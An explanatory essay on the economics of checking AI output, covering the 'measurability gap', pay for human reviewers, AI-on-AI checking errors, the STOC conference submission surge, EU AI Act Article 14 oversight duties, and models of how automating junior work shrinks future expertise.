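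A firm automates a task if a machine costs less than a worker. Work therefore falls into four kinds, depending on whether a machine is cheaper and whether the firm can afford to check the result.

| | Affordable to check | Too costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe industrial zone", such as predicting the shape of a protein | "Runaway risk zone", such as writing programs too long for anyone to read |
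| **Costly to automate** | "Human artisan zone", such as rewiring an old house | "Pure tacit zone", such as settling a long family dispute |

The runaway risk zone is the dangerous one because firms may use AI there anyway. They keep the savings, while other people bear much of the damage when something goes wrong. If AI does 1,000 tasks, nobody checks 400 of them, and a tenth of those 400 fail to do what people wanted, the result is 40 pieces of bad work that look like good work. Murray writes in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that companies often ship AI-written code that nobody has fully reviewed.

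Catalini and colleagues summarise the danger as a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. The gap can understate the danger. If AI can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can afford to check 50%, the gap is 10 points. But if only 30% of tasks are in both groups, AI can do another 30% that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and identify the unchecked tasks as the real source of risk.

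The paper covers reviewers' pay in less detail, and its core model takes wages as given. Its formula for output sets the elasticity of substitution between oversight and measurable work at 1, mainly for convenience. At that value, reviewers would earn a constant share of labour income in a competitive market, so their pay would rise with output. If the true value is below 1, they could gain much more, as the weavers did.

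The main equations also limit the share of AI's work that people can check, not the amount. If the share stays at half, doubling AI's work doubles the amount checked with no extra reviewers. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues add that reviewers' time cannot keep pace with AI's work, so the share must fall. That is plausible, but the claim that human time caps the economy's gains therefore depends on the extension.

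They expect firms to hire expert reviewers mainly where failure is expensive, as in health care, finance and defence. They also expect customers to pay a premium for a guarantee against failure, which they call "liability-as-a-service". A guarantee is worth little unless the firm offering it can cover the losses, so the owners of large firms may collect much of this premium instead of the people who do the checking.

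### Reviewers who train their replacements

A reviewer who corrects an AI's work also produces examples the AI can learn from. When a lawyer fixes an unusual clause, her correction can teach the system to handle the next one. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". Experts as a group might do better to withhold their corrections, but each expert gains from selling hers because a competitor will probably sell similar ones if she refuses.

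High pay gives firms more reason to automate checking, because it may be the last human task in the job and automating it would save a whole salary. The obvious way to automate it is to use AI to check AI.

An AI system that checks another's work may make the same mistakes. Suppose the first system gets 10% of items wrong. If the second misses 10% of those errors, 1% of all items get through with a fault. If the two have similar blind spots and the second misses 80% of the errors, 8% get through, even though the firm has recorded every item as having passed a check. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect AI checking to create false confidence.

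The size of this problem depends on how similar the systems are, and the paper assumes a large effect without measuring it. Some machine checks work differently from the AI that produced the work. A proof checker, for example, tests each logical step by fixed rules, so a fluent argument doesn't affect its result. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, also points out that AI tools can make reviewing faster and better. Biology therefore doesn't fix how much work a person can check, but if each reviewer can check more, firms may need fewer of them.

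### Too many papers to read

Theoretical computer science shows what can happen when work is produced faster than people can check it. A committee of 99 researchers chooses the papers for the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI lets people write papers on important open problems without understanding them.

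STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, even with new limits, and the conference's public list shows 1,665. That is about 17 papers per committee member if each paper has one reader, and several people usually read each one.

STOC's *Call for Papers* allows each author at most five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors may use AI, and so may reviewers if the authors consent, but people remain responsible for the papers, the reviews and the decisions. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper solely because the video is poor.

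If all 1,665 papers had a video of the minimum length, watching them would take 555 hours. Reviewers don't have to watch any, though, so the rule mostly adds to the authors' work. Someone who asked AI for a proof must now understand it well enough to explain it on camera. Along with the five-paper limit, this makes papers harder to produce again rather than easier to check.

Catalini and colleagues count mathematical proofs as easy to check. STOC's difficulties suggest that this is only partly true. Software can confirm that a proof is correct, but the committee must also decide whether the result matters and whether its authors can discuss it. As software takes over checking correctness, these judgements become the bottleneck.

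Machine-learning conferences face the same problem on a larger scale. STOC's committee reports that submissions to one such conference, ICLR, rose from 20,000 for 2026 to 60,000 for 2027. ICLR now limits each author to 20 papers, or to one if the author has never published at a major conference in the field.

None of this has made reviewing well paid, because conferences generally rely on volunteers. When pay for reviewing cannot rise, a shortage of reviewers leads to limits on submissions and heavier workloads. The same could happen at a firm that adds reviewing AI output to its employees' existing duties without paying them more.

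### What people earn for checking AI

Translation gives the clearest evidence on pay for reviewing AI's output, and it is discouraging. Chinese agencies have plenty of machine drafts for people to edit, but they pay less for editing than for a full translation. An editor can finish more pages in a day, so her daily earnings may fall by less than the rate does. Still, her pay is unlikely to get near the ceiling, because many people can do the work and many clients accept small mistakes.

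Radiologists and senior software developers also check AI's work, but there is no good evidence that this has raised their pay either.

### Oversight that the law requires

A firm may also employ a reviewer because the law requires one. It would then have to keep her even if AI became so reliable that she found no errors. Her pay is less secure than her job, because if the duty is loosely written, the firm can meet it by hiring the cheapest qualified person and assigning that person a very long queue of items to approve.

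Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known duty of this kind. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

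The article does not require a person to check every output. It sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for police, migration, border and asylum work where the law considers it disproportionate. Elsewhere, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it, so the effect on employment could be small.

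The duty does not apply yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. Under the original timetable, all the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the Act, says that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance harder than expected.

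Liability for the harm its AI causes gives a firm a reason to look for errors, but unlike a duty to employ someone, it lets the firm choose whether people or machines do the looking. In the earlier table, raising the loss from each fault from $200 to $5,000 raised a reviewer's value from $20 to $500 a day, and it raised the value of a good checking machine by just as much.

Rules can keep people at work after a machine has taken over their main task, as happened on American railways. Firemen tended the fires of steam locomotives. Diesel locomotives had no fire, but under a 1937 agreement with the firemen's union, railways kept firemen on most of them. The union argued that a second person in the cab kept watch and could help the driver in an emergency, so the remaining job was largely oversight. The railways considered this oversight unnecessary.

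In 1963 Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration. The arbitrators let railways phase out about 90% of firemen's jobs on freight trains and in rail yards, while protecting many of the longest-serving men. Some states had their own laws on crew size. In 1968 the US Supreme Court upheld Arkansas's laws, leaving legislators to weigh safety against cost.

The agreement preserved the job for about a quarter of a century, longer than the weavers' golden age. But like the typographers' guarantee, the final settlement did more for existing workers than for people who might have wanted the job later. The long argument over whether a second person made trains safer may recur with AI, because a reviewer who approves almost everything could be a valuable safeguard or a formality.

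### Who will learn to check

People usually learn to judge work by doing it first. A junior lawyer who has drafted a hundred contracts knows where the mistakes tend to be. If AI drafts the contracts, firms have less reason to hire junior lawyers, and in ten years there may be too few senior lawyers to check what AI writes. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They cite the relative fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI as an early sign, though interest rates and other causes may explain part of it.

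In their simplest version, a profession's stock of experience settles at the level where new practice replaces what is lost through retirement and forgetting:

stock of experience = (practice on real work + simulated practice) ÷ yearly rate of loss

If AI takes over three-quarters of the work people learn from, and nothing replaces it, a profession's stock of experience eventually falls by three-quarters. But if the profession loses 10% of its experience a year, only half of that decline happens in the first seven years. A firm that stops hiring beginners will therefore save money long before it runs short of experts.

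Simulated practice could fill the gap. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) suggests that AI could help people gain years of experience in months. Wu (2026), in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, proposes supervised apprenticeships in checking. But according to the original paper, if a simulation can reproduce a task perfectly, AI can probably learn the task from it too. Simulation may therefore work best for teaching skills that people will soon no longer need.

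### Higher pay for seniors, fewer reasons to start

A shortage of experts should raise their pay, but *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows why higher pay may not attract enough beginners. In its model, people work for two periods. They can either enter a career that starts with junior work and leads to better-paid senior work, or take a job in which experience makes no difference. Junior and senior work are complements, and machines can do only the junior work.

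Once firms adopt the machine, junior pay falls to what the machine costs. Cheaper junior work makes seniors more valuable, so their pay rises. The table applies the model's wage formulas to a career that used to pay $30,000 a year in the first half and $60,000 in the second. It assumes that junior work accounts for a third of the value of output, and that people starting out discount later pay by half, equivalent to an interest rate of about 3.5% over 20 years.

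| Cost saving from automating junior work | Junior pay | Senior pay | Average pay over the career | Value to a beginner (junior pay + half of senior pay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $60,000 | $45,000 | $60,000 |
| 10% | $27,000 | $63,200 | $45,100 | $58,600 |
| 30% | $21,000 | $71,700 | $46,400 | $56,900 |
| 70% | $9,000 | $109,500 | $59,300 | $63,800 |

With a saving of 10%, average pay over the career rises slightly, but the career is worth less to a beginner because more of the money comes late. Suppose she could instead take a job that pays $39,500 throughout, which is worth $59,250 to her on the same basis. Before automation she would have chosen the career with rising pay, but now she takes the fixed-pay job, even though she will earn and produce less over her lifetime.

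When enough people make this choice, the economy's long-run output falls, even though the machine is cheaper than the workers it replaces. Asriyan and colleagues prove that this always happens when the cost saving is small enough. A large saving has the opposite effect, because senior pay rises enough to make up for the wait. Automating senior tasks also draws people into the career, since it raises junior pay.

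Current seniors gain the most because they earned the old junior wage when they were young and now receive the new senior wage. Output also rises at first, because the economy still has all the experts it trained before. The loss appears only when those experts retire and fewer people are ready to replace them.

In the account of Catalini and colleagues, firms check AI output too little because other people bear the risk. In the model of Asriyan and colleagues, by contrast, every market works perfectly and people can borrow against their future pay. Experience still becomes scarcer, and no policy can prevent the fall in output without making at least some workers worse off. But the model leaves out harm from unchecked AI. If experienced people also protect the public from bad AI output, losing them does more harm than the model implies, and the case for subsidising training is stronger.

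Asriyan and colleagues used US census data from 1970 to 2020 to compare industries where robots mainly threatened younger workers' tasks with industries where they threatened older workers' tasks more, holding the overall threat constant. When an industry's exposure was one standard deviation more tilted towards the young, its employment fell by about a further 10%. Its workforce also grew older, and annual pay growth was faster for the workers who stayed.

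These results fit the theory, but other explanations are possible. If firms find it easier to lay off younger workers or stop hiring them, robots that do young people's work will cut employment faster and leave an older workforce. That alone would not explain why pay rises faster with experience, so the pay result is stronger evidence for the theory. None of the results show that fewer people became experts, and the effects of factory robots may differ from those of AI that drafts contracts.

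Asriyan and colleagues also used the model to estimate robots' effect on the whole economy. They classed 21% of junior tasks and 6% of senior tasks as doable by robots. With cost savings of 30%, output, including work at home, rises by 2.6%, compared with about 3.5% if people ignored the delay in pay when choosing careers. In this estimate, the weaker incentive to gain experience reduces the gain by about a quarter.

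In the model, junior pay falls until everyone who wants a junior job has one. So far, firms using AI seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer young people rather than cutting their pay. Beginners may then lose the chance to gain experience, even if they would accept low pay. If so, a higher wage for senior reviewers will not produce more of them until firms have a reason to train people whose current work a machine can do more cheaply.
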